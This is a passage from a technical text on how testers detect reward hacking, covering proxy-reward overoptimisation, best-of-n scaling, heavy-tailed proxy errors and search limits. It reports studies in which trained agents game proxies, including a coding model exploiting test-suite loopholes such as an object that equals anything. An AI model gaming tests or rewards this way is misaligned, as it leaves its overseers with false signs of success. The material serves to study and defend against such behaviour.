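Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, so $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ is the candidate's score for that behaviour. The number $\beta$ represents the designer's competence, and $P(w)$ is how plausible the candidate was beforehand. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, which corrects for candidates that would score almost any behaviour highly.

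In their example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and writes a reward for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. Once deployed, the robot meets lava. Two candidate reward functions might differ only in that one penalises lava heavily and the other ignores it. The training map has no lava, so no behaviour there touches any, and both $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ and $Z(w)$ are the same for the two candidates. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the candidates' relative plausibility doesn't change. It does provide evidence against a candidate that rewards walking on grass, because a competent designer with that goal would have written a different reward.

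Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled candidate reward functions from this distribution and had the robot plan for the worst case among them. This robot avoided the lava far more often than one that optimized the reward as written. They also tested a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed in training, but one registered lava as the target at deployment. The robot that optimized the written reward could head for that lava, while the cautious one preferred targets on which both sensors agreed.

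A tester can also use the same sample to check the written reward in a new environment, by computing the best policy under that reward and scoring that policy under every candidate reward. If the scores vary widely, the written reward depends on a question that the training environments did not settle.

Evaluating the behaviour an alternative reward would have produced requires solving a planning problem, so the researchers approximated $Z(w)$. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The most serious limitation is that the candidates must include something close to the true objective. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would describe what the designer wants, and every reward function in the sample would be wrong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes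 the assumption of weighted sums and requires only that the tester can start from a prior and approximately update it. This allows richer candidates, though someone still has to choose which ones to include.

Designers can also supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The method in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these rewards as independent evidence about the same true objective and combines them into a single distribution over possible objectives.

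### Searching for revealing environments

Some environments are much more informative than others. Suppose three candidates for the boat's true reward remain, in which finishing is worth as much as hitting 10, 40 or 100 targets. On a course with no lagoon, all three make the boat finish, so watching it doesn't help the designer tell which is right. On the lagoon course, the first two make the boat loop and the third makes it finish, so the designer can immediately rule some of them out.

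In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) automated this search. Their system keeps a sample of candidate rewards, as in inverse reward design, and randomly draws a set of possible environments. For each environment, it estimates how much the designer's response would reduce uncertainty about the true reward. It shows the designer the most informative environment, the designer revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

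The search looks for informative environments, which are those where plausible candidate reward functions lead to different behaviour. The current reward has a good chance of being wrong in these environments, so the search tends to find failures even though it doesn't look for them directly.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and steering effort. One comparison method chose environments at random, and another chose the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, whose true reward the researchers knew, the new method reached a good reward faster than either. Crowded roads were often uninformative because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. One revealing case was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where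 the current reward led to a crash.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own university then designed rewards with all three methods. He and Dragan counted breaches of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the track, in environments the experts had not seen. Rewards designed with the new method led to the fewest breaches. Some of the behaviour that experts rated worst broke none of the rules, including several cases in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. A tester who searched for rule breaches would have missed this behaviour, because the rules were an incomplete proxy for good driving.

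Each round requires solving a planning problem for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. With 100 candidates and 200 environments, that is 20,000 planning problems before the designer sees anything. The simulated car had simple enough dynamics to solve many of these at once, but most systems don't. The search also favours environments where the candidates lead to different behaviour, so it can miss one where they all lead to the same bad behaviour.

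### Training against correlated proxies

Once a tester has a set of plausible objectives, designers can train a policy to do well on all of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with a proxy reward function and an existing policy, called the reference policy. They consider every reward function that has a chosen correlation $r$ with the proxy over the situations the reference policy visits, and train a new policy to maximise its return under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest return.

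They don't have to sample the set, because the worst case has a formula. With rewards scaled so that the reference policy averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a policy's worst return is

$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2},$$

where $m$ is its average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Take a policy with $m = 3$ and $\chi^2 = 25$, so that the last square root is 4. If $r = 0.9$, its worst return is about 0.96, so it is better than the reference policy whichever reward in the set is the true one. If $r = 0.3$, its worst return is about −2.9. The less the designers trust the proxy, the more a policy has to gain on it to justify unfamiliar behaviour.

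The researchers compared their method with ORPO, an earlier one that also penalises departures from the reference policy but doesn't optimise for the worst reward in the set. In a traffic simulation, the worst-case return was about −268 with their method and −19,600 with ORPO, but their policy had a lower return on the true reward, at 12.7 compared with 16.9. In a simulated pandemic, however, their policy did better on the true reward as well, at 1.25 compared with −1.04.

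They also tested the finished policies with a reward sweep. For each of several correlations, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights and scored every policy on all of them. This takes far less compute than the earlier sweeps because it requires no new training. When a reward is a weighted sum of features, a tester can measure a policy's average features once and then score it on each new set of weights with a single line of arithmetic. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the policy trained on the worst case had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This kind of sweep shows how fragile an existing policy is, but not what training on each of those rewards would have produced.

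Designers rarely know $r$. Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values of $r$ and kept the one with the best worst-case return, but they acknowledge having no principled way to choose. The choice matters a great deal. In the traffic simulation, a policy trained with $r = 0.9$ had a worst-case return of about −95,000 when evaluated at $r = 0.3$, compared with −268 for the policy trained at 0.3.

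A correlation over the situations the reference policy visits also puts no limit on the reward anywhere else, so a policy that reaches new situations could get an arbitrarily bad true return there. The researchers left runs that reached new situations out of their worst-case figures and reported separately how often they occurred. They found none for the traffic policy trained with their method.

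### When every candidate is bad

All these methods choose among objectives that somebody has already thought to include. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that every one of them may be bad. He was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal for agents whose reward is an adjustable combination of measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter. Byrnes notes that a capable agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward also includes the user's feedback, the agent can increase its reward by forcing the user to give good feedback. He calls such a space of rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because a system that adjusts 100 weights doesn't help if every setting is dangerous.

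A small change to the boat race produces this situation. Suppose the boat can also circle for a while, hit 45 targets in total, and still finish before time runs out. Its return is then $a + 45b$, which is more than the $a + 10b$ for finishing directly whenever $b > 0$. Raising $a$ can stop the boat from looping forever, but it cannot make the boat go straight to the finish. If the true objective is to finish quickly, every weighting with $b > 0$ now fails, including those with $a > 50b$, which looked safe before.

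That region looked safe because the first calculation compared only two behaviours. Computing the best policy over all behaviours would have revealed the third, if the simulated course allowed it. Byrnes's examples are harder to catch this way. A small simulation of a fitness assistant would probably not include paint shakers or any way to coerce the user, so a sweep inside it could show large safe regions that don't exist in the real world.

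Byrnes argues from examples that every option is bad, and his argument is about agents much more capable than the ones in these experiments. The claim doesn't hold in general. In Hungry Thirsty, the grid of rewards includes the true objective, which gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Byrnes also thinks that a good reward function for powerful agents probably exists, although nobody yet knows how to write it. His objection applies more strongly to using a sweep to pick a reward and then trusting it than to using one to look for gaming. If every point on the map fails, designers learn that changing the weights won't be enough and that the reward needs a new term.

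For the boat, the new term could be a penalty of $c$ points per second. If the detour through the lagoon takes 70 seconds and yields 35 extra targets, the direct route scores higher when $70c > 35b$, or $c > b/2$. Together with $a > 50b$, this makes the direct finish the best of the three behaviours. The designers would still have to think of the penalty, because a sweep over $a$ and $b$ doesn't include it.

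## Raising the optimisation pressure

Nobody can compute the best policy for a language model or a realistic simulator, so a proxy may look safe in these settings only because nothing has optimised it hard enough. A tester can check this by keeping the proxy fixed, raising the optimisation pressure in steps, and measuring the true objective at each step.

Tests that apply weak optimisation pressure miss faults because they rarely reach the outputs that contain them. Suppose a reward model ranks a language model's answers well, except that the answers with the top 0.1 percent of scores are all fabrications. A single random answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being one of these fabrications. With the same reward model, the chance rises to 1 percent if the tester keeps the highest-scoring of ten answers, and to 63 percent with the highest-scoring of 1,000.

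### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, researchers draw $n$ outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The method needs no training and works with any proxy that returns a score, so testing a range of optimisation pressures this way usually takes the fewest resources.

The usual measure of how far selection has moved from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the outputs the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under the new policy than under the old. For best-of-n it has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For one random draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower. If no two outputs tie, the divergence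 is

$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 10$ this gives 2.303 − 0.900 = 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for $n = 1{,}000$ it gives 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91. Taking a hundred times as many samples increases the divergence only about fourfold, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. Best-of-n is therefore a local search. If a model produces some exploit once in a billion answers, 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, whereas reinforcement learning may approach it through many small changes that each raise the reward.

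A single batch is enough for the whole sweep. The tester generates $N$ outputs for a prompt and sorts them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If $V_i$ is the true score of output $i$ in that order, the average true score of best-of-n is

$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, V_i,$$

where the fraction is the share of all groups of $n$ outputs in which output $i$ scores highest. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the top 50 outputs carry more than 99 percent of the weight, so a tester who can afford few reference judgements should spend most of them there. Estimates with $n$ close to $N$ rest on very few outputs per prompt and need many prompts.

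In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a sample with both proxy and true reward scores to find the "hacking threshold", the $n$ beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only among its highest scores. Even when only the top 5 percent were misleading, a gentler selection rule that sometimes picks lower-scoring responses obtained about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n from around $n = 50$. By that point, 92 percent of best-of-n's picks come from the top 5 percent.

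### Overoptimising a reward model

Collecting human judgements at every level of pressure is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores stood in for the true objective. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised GPT-3 models' answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

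The gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fitted its change from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses, and both depend on the proxy and the method. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score under best-of-n rises from 0.83 at $n = 10$ to a peak of 1.00 near $n = 150$, so a tester who stopped at 100 samples would see only improvement. The score then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 and 0.66 at 60,000.

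Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies gave smaller values of $\beta$, and proxies trained on more comparisons were also more robust to optimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

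Both the gains and the losses took far more divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, so 6 nats under one method is not comparable to 6 nats under the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. They also tried the usual safeguard of penalising divergence during training. This had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

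The experiment measures how a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how the gold model might depart from what people want. The researchers also warned that their formulas might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

Later work extended these results to newer methods and models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on the open Qwen3 models. They varied the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square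 root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

Their theory explains why. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more pressure can't raise this limit. If $p$ is 0.01, that happens at about 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons, or best of 35, and at about 8.7 nats with 300,000 comparisons, or best of 16,000. Nobody knows $p$ for a real reward model, but the direction is useful: a proxy trained on more data needs a longer sweep before the absence of a fall means much.

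### The tail of the proxy's error

Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples showed that whether the true score eventually falls depends on the proxy's largest errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also treat the proxy as the true value plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ shrinks, as $t$ grows, more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$.

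Designers often limit a model's divergence from its starting point, hoping this will keep it from exploiting the proxy much. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet no more true value than the starting model. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. If those outputs have probability $p$ under the starting model and $q$ under the policy, with both small, the divergence is roughly $q \ln(q/p)$.

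The table works this out for two kinds of error.

| Initial chance of an error above $t$ | New policy's behaviour | Gain in average proxy score | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | Error above 1,000, once in 100 outputs | about 15 | 0.15 |
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | Error above 1,000,000, once in 100,000 outputs | about 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | Error above 1,000, once in 100 outputs | about 10 | 9.9 |
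| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | Error above 1,000,000, once in 100,000 outputs | about 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, making the exploit rarer and more extreme keeps the gain and removes almost all of the divergence, so no nonzero limit on divergence rules out the exploit. With the light tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. But selecting outputs by proxy score has a similar problem. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has a much lighter tail, then as the proxy threshold rises, the outputs above it end up no better on average than ordinary ones.

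A light-tailed error protects the true value if the two are independent, but may not if they are related. For example, suppose the proxy scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but makes bell-curve errors on mediocre ones. If those errors vary more than the true value does, nearly all the highest-scoring outputs will eventually be mediocre as optimisation pressure rises.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1 percent of the time would diverge by 13 nats, as much as picking the best of 1.7 million samples, but would gain only about 0.02 points. They therefore suspect that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from dependence, meaning that outputs the proxy overrates tend to have features that make them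 worse. However, they drew 16,000 answers from a chat model, and a sample of that size reveals little about errors that occur once in a billion, so a light-looking tail is weak evidence about much stronger optimisation.

For problems with definite answers, a tester can compare the tails directly. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. At small $n$, the group with the higher average score tends to win. At large $n$, the group whose scores vary more wins, because it produces more extreme values. If both groups follow bell curves, and right answers have the higher mean ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but wrong answers the larger standard deviation ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$), accuracy rises and later falls. The wrong answers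 catch up at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1, $n^\star$ is about 3,000 when the standard deviations differ by 0.25 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A small error in estimating the standard deviations therefore shifts the turning point by a large amount, so the formula is better for deciding whether to extend a sweep than for setting a safe limit.

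Yano and colleagues used six reward models that ranked highly on a recent benchmark to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers had the higher average score in 89 percent of pairs, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. The conditions for accuracy to rise and then fall are therefore common even with good reward models. Accuracy did fall at large $n$ in some settings, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on the GSM8K maths problems.

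### Sudden changes in trained policies

Unlike best-of-n, training changes the model, so it can produce behaviour that the starting model would almost never show, sometimes abruptly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced the intended quantity with a related one, or measured it in only part of the environment. Five of the nine led to lower true reward as agents became more capable, and in four of those five the fall was sudden.

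In one traffic simulation, cars joined a motorway from a slip road, and the true objective included keeping the average journey time short. The proxy used average speed instead. Small neural networks learned to merge their car, slowing the traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road permanently. The many cars on the motorway kept their speed, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car never finished its journey, so the average journey time rose sharply.

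Pan and colleagues raised the pressure in four ways.

| Source of pressure | How they raised it | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (merging traffic) | More parameters | Rose | Fell suddenly |
| Training steps (Riverraid) | Longer training | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Action resolution (traffic) | Rounded each acceleration less coarsely | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Observation quality (COVID-19) | Tested more of the population at random | No clear change | Fell slightly |

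Sweeping only one of these can miss a fault. The Riverraid proxy in the table gave too little weight to smooth movement. Pan and colleagues' summary of the nine proxies is based mainly on model size and lists this one as harmless, but longer training exposed the fault. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward in advance wouldn't have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in most of the cases where hacking occurred.

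They also tested whether a detector could identify bad policies without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a smaller one that behaved acceptably. They measured how often a detector gave a random bad policy a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one; guessing would score 50 percent. Two detectors that averaged the difference over time scored 89 percent on a traffic bottleneck task, but 45 and 60 percent on the COVID-19 task. A third, which used the range of the differences, scored 88 percent on the COVID-19 task but 57 percent on one of the merging tasks. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. An unusually good policy can also trigger the detectors.

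Language models trained on software tests show a similar pattern. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete test suite with three deliberate loopholes, one of which accepted an object that compares as equal to anything. The pass rate on these tests climbed to 86 percent, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. By the end, about 65 percent of solutions were hacks, meaning they passed at least 80 percent of the incomplete tests and under 10 percent of the complete ones.

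The hack rate did not stay above 25 percent until around step 164, about 60 steps after the true pass rate had peaked. In between, the model produced more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. A tester who counted only clear hacks would have noticed the problem late.

### Reading a pressure sweep

The basic chart plots the proxy and true scores against optimisation pressure, with both scores rescaled to start at the same value. A logarithmic pressure axis suits $n$, training steps and parameters, because the interesting changes often span several factors of ten. The tester should draw a separate chart for each source of pressure. Plotting the true score against the proxy score helps compare methods, but it would be nearly useless for Pan and colleagues' action-resolution sweep, in which the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed flat.

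The average true score can rise even when the score falls on some prompts. Suppose the true score starts at 0.6 on every prompt. Stronger selection raises it to 0.7 on 90 percent of prompts and lowers it to 0 on the rest, where an exploit is available. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.63. Plotting the share of prompts whose true score has dropped alongside the average would reveal the problem.

Several signs can precede a fall in the average:

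- The true score levels off while the proxy score keeps rising.
- Wrong answers' proxy scores vary more than right answers' do, even though right answers still score higher on average.
- More outputs pass the proxy but only partly pass the reference judgement.
- The policy starts to act differently from a trusted one, even if its true score hasn't changed yet.

Beigi and colleagues found another early sign of sustained hacking by questioning the model. At each checkpoint, they showed it a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions well crossed 35 percent about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5 percent, the hack rate reached 37 percent within 20 steps when scores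 on these questions were high, compared with 5 percent when they were low. They chose the 35 percent threshold to describe these runs, so it may not carry over to other models or to loopholes that nobody planted.

None of these signs is certain to appear. Gao and colleagues could extrapolate from 1,000 samples to 60,000 because the proxy's errors affected selection gradually, so some of their effect was already visible in the smaller samples. An exploit that no agent has yet found does not affect the curve, so even a close fit will not reveal it. Behaviour can then jump when an agent finds the exploit, as it did in the small environments. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch reward hacking.

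A tester should therefore measure behaviour at higher pressure than the designers plan to use. For a system that will pick the best of 100 answers, the tester could go up to the best of 10,000. If behaviour differs between two neighbouring pressure levels, testing levels between them will show whether the change is gradual or sudden, and reading the top-scoring outputs from each side will show what changed.

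Model size is the hardest source of optimisation pressure to increase, because the model that designers want to test is often the largest they have. Sweeps on smaller models can reveal a faulty proxy, but finding no gaming in them doesn't show that the proxy is sound for larger models. Beigi and colleagues found that 48 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions were hacks, compared with only 8 percent when they repeated the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same tests with the same loopholes.

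## Why exhaustive search fails as dimensions grow

Stronger selection and longer training reveal only the exploits they happen to reach. A tester who scored every possible output would be certain to find the proxy optimum, but this is practical only when the outputs are very short.

### Every one-token reply

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, symbols or pieces of code. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the ten were among the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

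Even two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The first ranked "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own) near the top, while the second ranked "freedom" first. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave many of its lowest to fragments of code. Both ranked words for minority groups close to the bottom.

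The researchers also compared the models with people, using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. On more than 7,000 items, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.55 with one another and 0.29 with the visitors' ranking. Excluding ties, two models typically ordered just over three quarters of pairs the same way, while a model and the visitors agreed on just under two thirds. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

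Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness caused this. If the names of identity groups appear mostly in unsafe answers that human raters reject, a reward model can learn to give those names low scores. The website's visitors aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures, so a difference from their ranking doesn't prove that a model is wrong. A gap of more than 6,000 places is still a good reason to investigate.

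Changing "greatest" to "best" barely affected the scores. Changing it to "worst" didn't simply reverse them, because many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. A tester can therefore find suspect scores with little effort by looking for tokens that score well on opposite questions. "Depends" is a defensible answer to either question, but "sonder" can't be both the best and the worst thing ever. On average, scores also differed more among positive words when the question asked for the best thing, and more among negative words when it asked for the worst.

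Common words also scored higher. For the "best" question, this effect was statistically significant in all ten models. Common words tend to be more positive, and after the researchers controlled for that, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers suggest that reward models inherit this preference from the language models they are built on. If it also holds in longer answers, replacing a rare word with a common one could raise the score without improving the answer.

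This method is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token reply for a given model and question. A random sample of 1,000 tokens from the larger vocabulary would have had only a 0.4 percent chance of including that reply. But the guarantee covers only one question at a time and only one-token replies.

### Counting replies and rewards

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible replies by 256,000. The times in the table assume a tester can score 10,000 replies a second.

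| Tokens in the reply | Possible replies | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256,000 | 26 seconds |
| 2 | $6.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 76 days |
| 3 | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | 53,000 years |
| 4 | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 14 billion years |

With a thousand times more computing power, testing every two-token reply would be easy, but testing every three-token reply would still take 53 years. Most of these replies are nonsense, so a tester could try only the 1,000 most common words. Testing every three-word reply would then take 28 hours, but testing every five-word reply would take about 3,000 years. Limiting the words would also exclude the strange strings on which a reward model is most likely to make mistakes. For longer replies, Christian and colleagues used the reward model's gradients to look for high scores instead of searching exhaustively.

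Reward functions multiply in the same way. Booth and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty sweep, with nine values for each of four weights, started from $9^4 = 6{,}561$ reward functions and kept 5,196. Their Q-learning agents were quick enough to train ten times on each. Booth and colleagues report that agents using deep learning took between 3 and 11 minutes each, so repeating the sweep with one deep-learning algorithm would have required

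$$5{,}196 \times 10 \times 3 \text{ minutes} \approx 108 \text{ days}$$

on a single machine at best, and about 397 days at worst. This is why they compared deep-learning algorithms on only 107 reward functions, which takes 2 to 8 days per algorithm.

Four is a small number of weights for a reward function. With ten weights and nine values each, there are 3.5 billion combinations, and training just one agent on each would take between 20,000 and 73,000 machine-years. Halving the grid spacing, which raises the number of values per weight from 9 to 17, would multiply the training time by 578.

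The shortcuts that help in small environments do little to make exhaustive search practical when there are many weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a tester can fix the size of one weight and vary the others. For ten weights, that still leaves hundreds of millions of combinations. The tester can save more by skipping the points between two rewards that share a best policy, but this requires computing best policies exactly, which is rarely possible in environments that need ten weights.

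### Why random directions miss

If we ignore overall scale, a reward function with $d$ weights is a direction in $d$-dimensional space. When $d$ is large, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. About two thirds of pairs are within 6 degrees of a right angle with 100 weights, and within 0.6 degrees with 10,000.

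Suppose a fault appears only when the reward points within an angle $t$ of some target direction. On a globe with the target at the north pole, the possible directions at an angle $x$ from the target form a circle of latitude, whose length is proportional to $\sin x$. These circles are short near the pole and longest at the equator. In $d$ dimensions, their size is proportional to $(\sin x)^{d-2}$, so almost all the space is near the equator. Adding up the circles from 0 to $t$, and dividing by the total, gives the chance that a random direction lands close enough:

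$$P(\text{angle} \le t) = \frac{\int_0^t (\sin x)^{d-2}\,dx}{\int_0^\pi (\sin x)^{d-2}\,dx} \approx \frac{(\sin t)^{d-1}}{\sqrt{2\pi d}\,\cos t}.$$

The approximation works well when $t$ is not close to 90 degrees. The sine of 30 degrees is one half, so when $t$ is 30 degrees, each extra weight roughly halves the chance of hitting the target.

| Number of weights | Chance of landing within 30 degrees |
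|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 35 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,500 |
| 20 | 1 in 5 million |
| 50 | 1 in $9 \times 10^{15}$ |

Thirty degrees is a generous target. For one of 10 degrees, each extra weight divides the chance by almost six.

Some faults cover a much larger region and remain easy to find. In the simplified boat race, looping beat finishing whenever $a < 50b$, where $a$ was the reward for finishing and $b$ the reward for each target. Adding eight more weights that affect neither route does not change this condition, so the same share of random rewards would still fail, and a few dozen draws would find some. Extra dimensions make random search less effective when the fault requires many weights to be close to particular values at once.

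### How many queries a smooth function needs

Real scores are rarely arbitrary. If a small change in the settings can change the score only slightly, each test also provides information about nearby combinations of settings. This reduces the number of tests needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of settings.

Let each of $d$ settings range from 0 to 1, and let $g(x)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates the result at settings $x$. Suppose $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that moving every setting by at most $\delta$ changes $g$ by at most $L\delta$. The tester wants to know whether $g$ reaches $\varepsilon$ anywhere.

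Divide each setting's range into $m = L/2\varepsilon$ equal parts, assuming for simplicity that this is a whole number. This cuts the space into $m^d$ boxes with sides of length $2\varepsilon/L$. Now imagine that every test so far has returned 0. If the tester has made fewer than $m^d$ tests, at least one box has had no test inside it. A function could be 0 everywhere else and rise inside that box like a pyramid, at the steepest slope allowed. The centre of the box is $\varepsilon/L$ from its sides, so the peak would be exactly $\varepsilon$ high. The tests so far can't distinguish this function from one that is 0 everywhere, so ruling out the peak takes at least

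$$\left(\frac{L}{2\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

tests. One test at the centre of every box is also enough to rule out anything higher than $\varepsilon$, so no cleverer method can do much better.

For a very smooth function with $L = 1$, finding a peak of 0.1 takes 25 tests with two settings, about 9.8 million with ten and $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ with twenty. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because every result is 0 until a test lands in the right box. Choosing tests at random doesn't help much either. With ten settings and a peak equally likely to be in any box, a million random tests have at most a 10 percent chance of finding it.

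The bound also assumes that the tester knows $L$. Overestimating $L$ by a factor of two multiplies the number of tests by $2^d$, or about 1,000 with ten settings. In a reward sweep, a suitable $L$ may not exist. The true return can jump where the best policy changes, as in the boat race, so it may not fall gradually around a narrow region of bad behaviour.

### When only a few weights matter

These bounds describe the worst case, in which a fault may depend on every setting. Many searches succeed because only a few settings matter. Bergstra and Bengio's *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012) explains how to use this when tuning machine-learning systems, and the argument also applies to searching for faults.

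Suppose a tester can run nine tests on two settings, only one of which affects the result. A 3-by-3 grid covers only three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random points cover nine different values. The difference grows quickly with the number of settings. A grid with three values for each of ten settings has 59,049 points, but if only two settings matter, it covers only nine distinct combinations of those two. The same number of random draws would produce 59,049 different combinations.

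Bergstra and Bengio found that only a few settings really mattered for most of their data sets, but that these settings differed from one data set to the next. Random search helps because the tester doesn't need to know in advance which settings are important.

The number of random draws needed to find a fault depends on how many weights must be right together. If a fault appears only when two weights each fall in a particular tenth of their range, a random draw has a one in 100 chance of finding it, whether there are ten weights or a thousand. If ten weights must each fall in a particular tenth, the chance drops to one in 10 billion, and random search is no more practical than a grid.

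### Covering arrays

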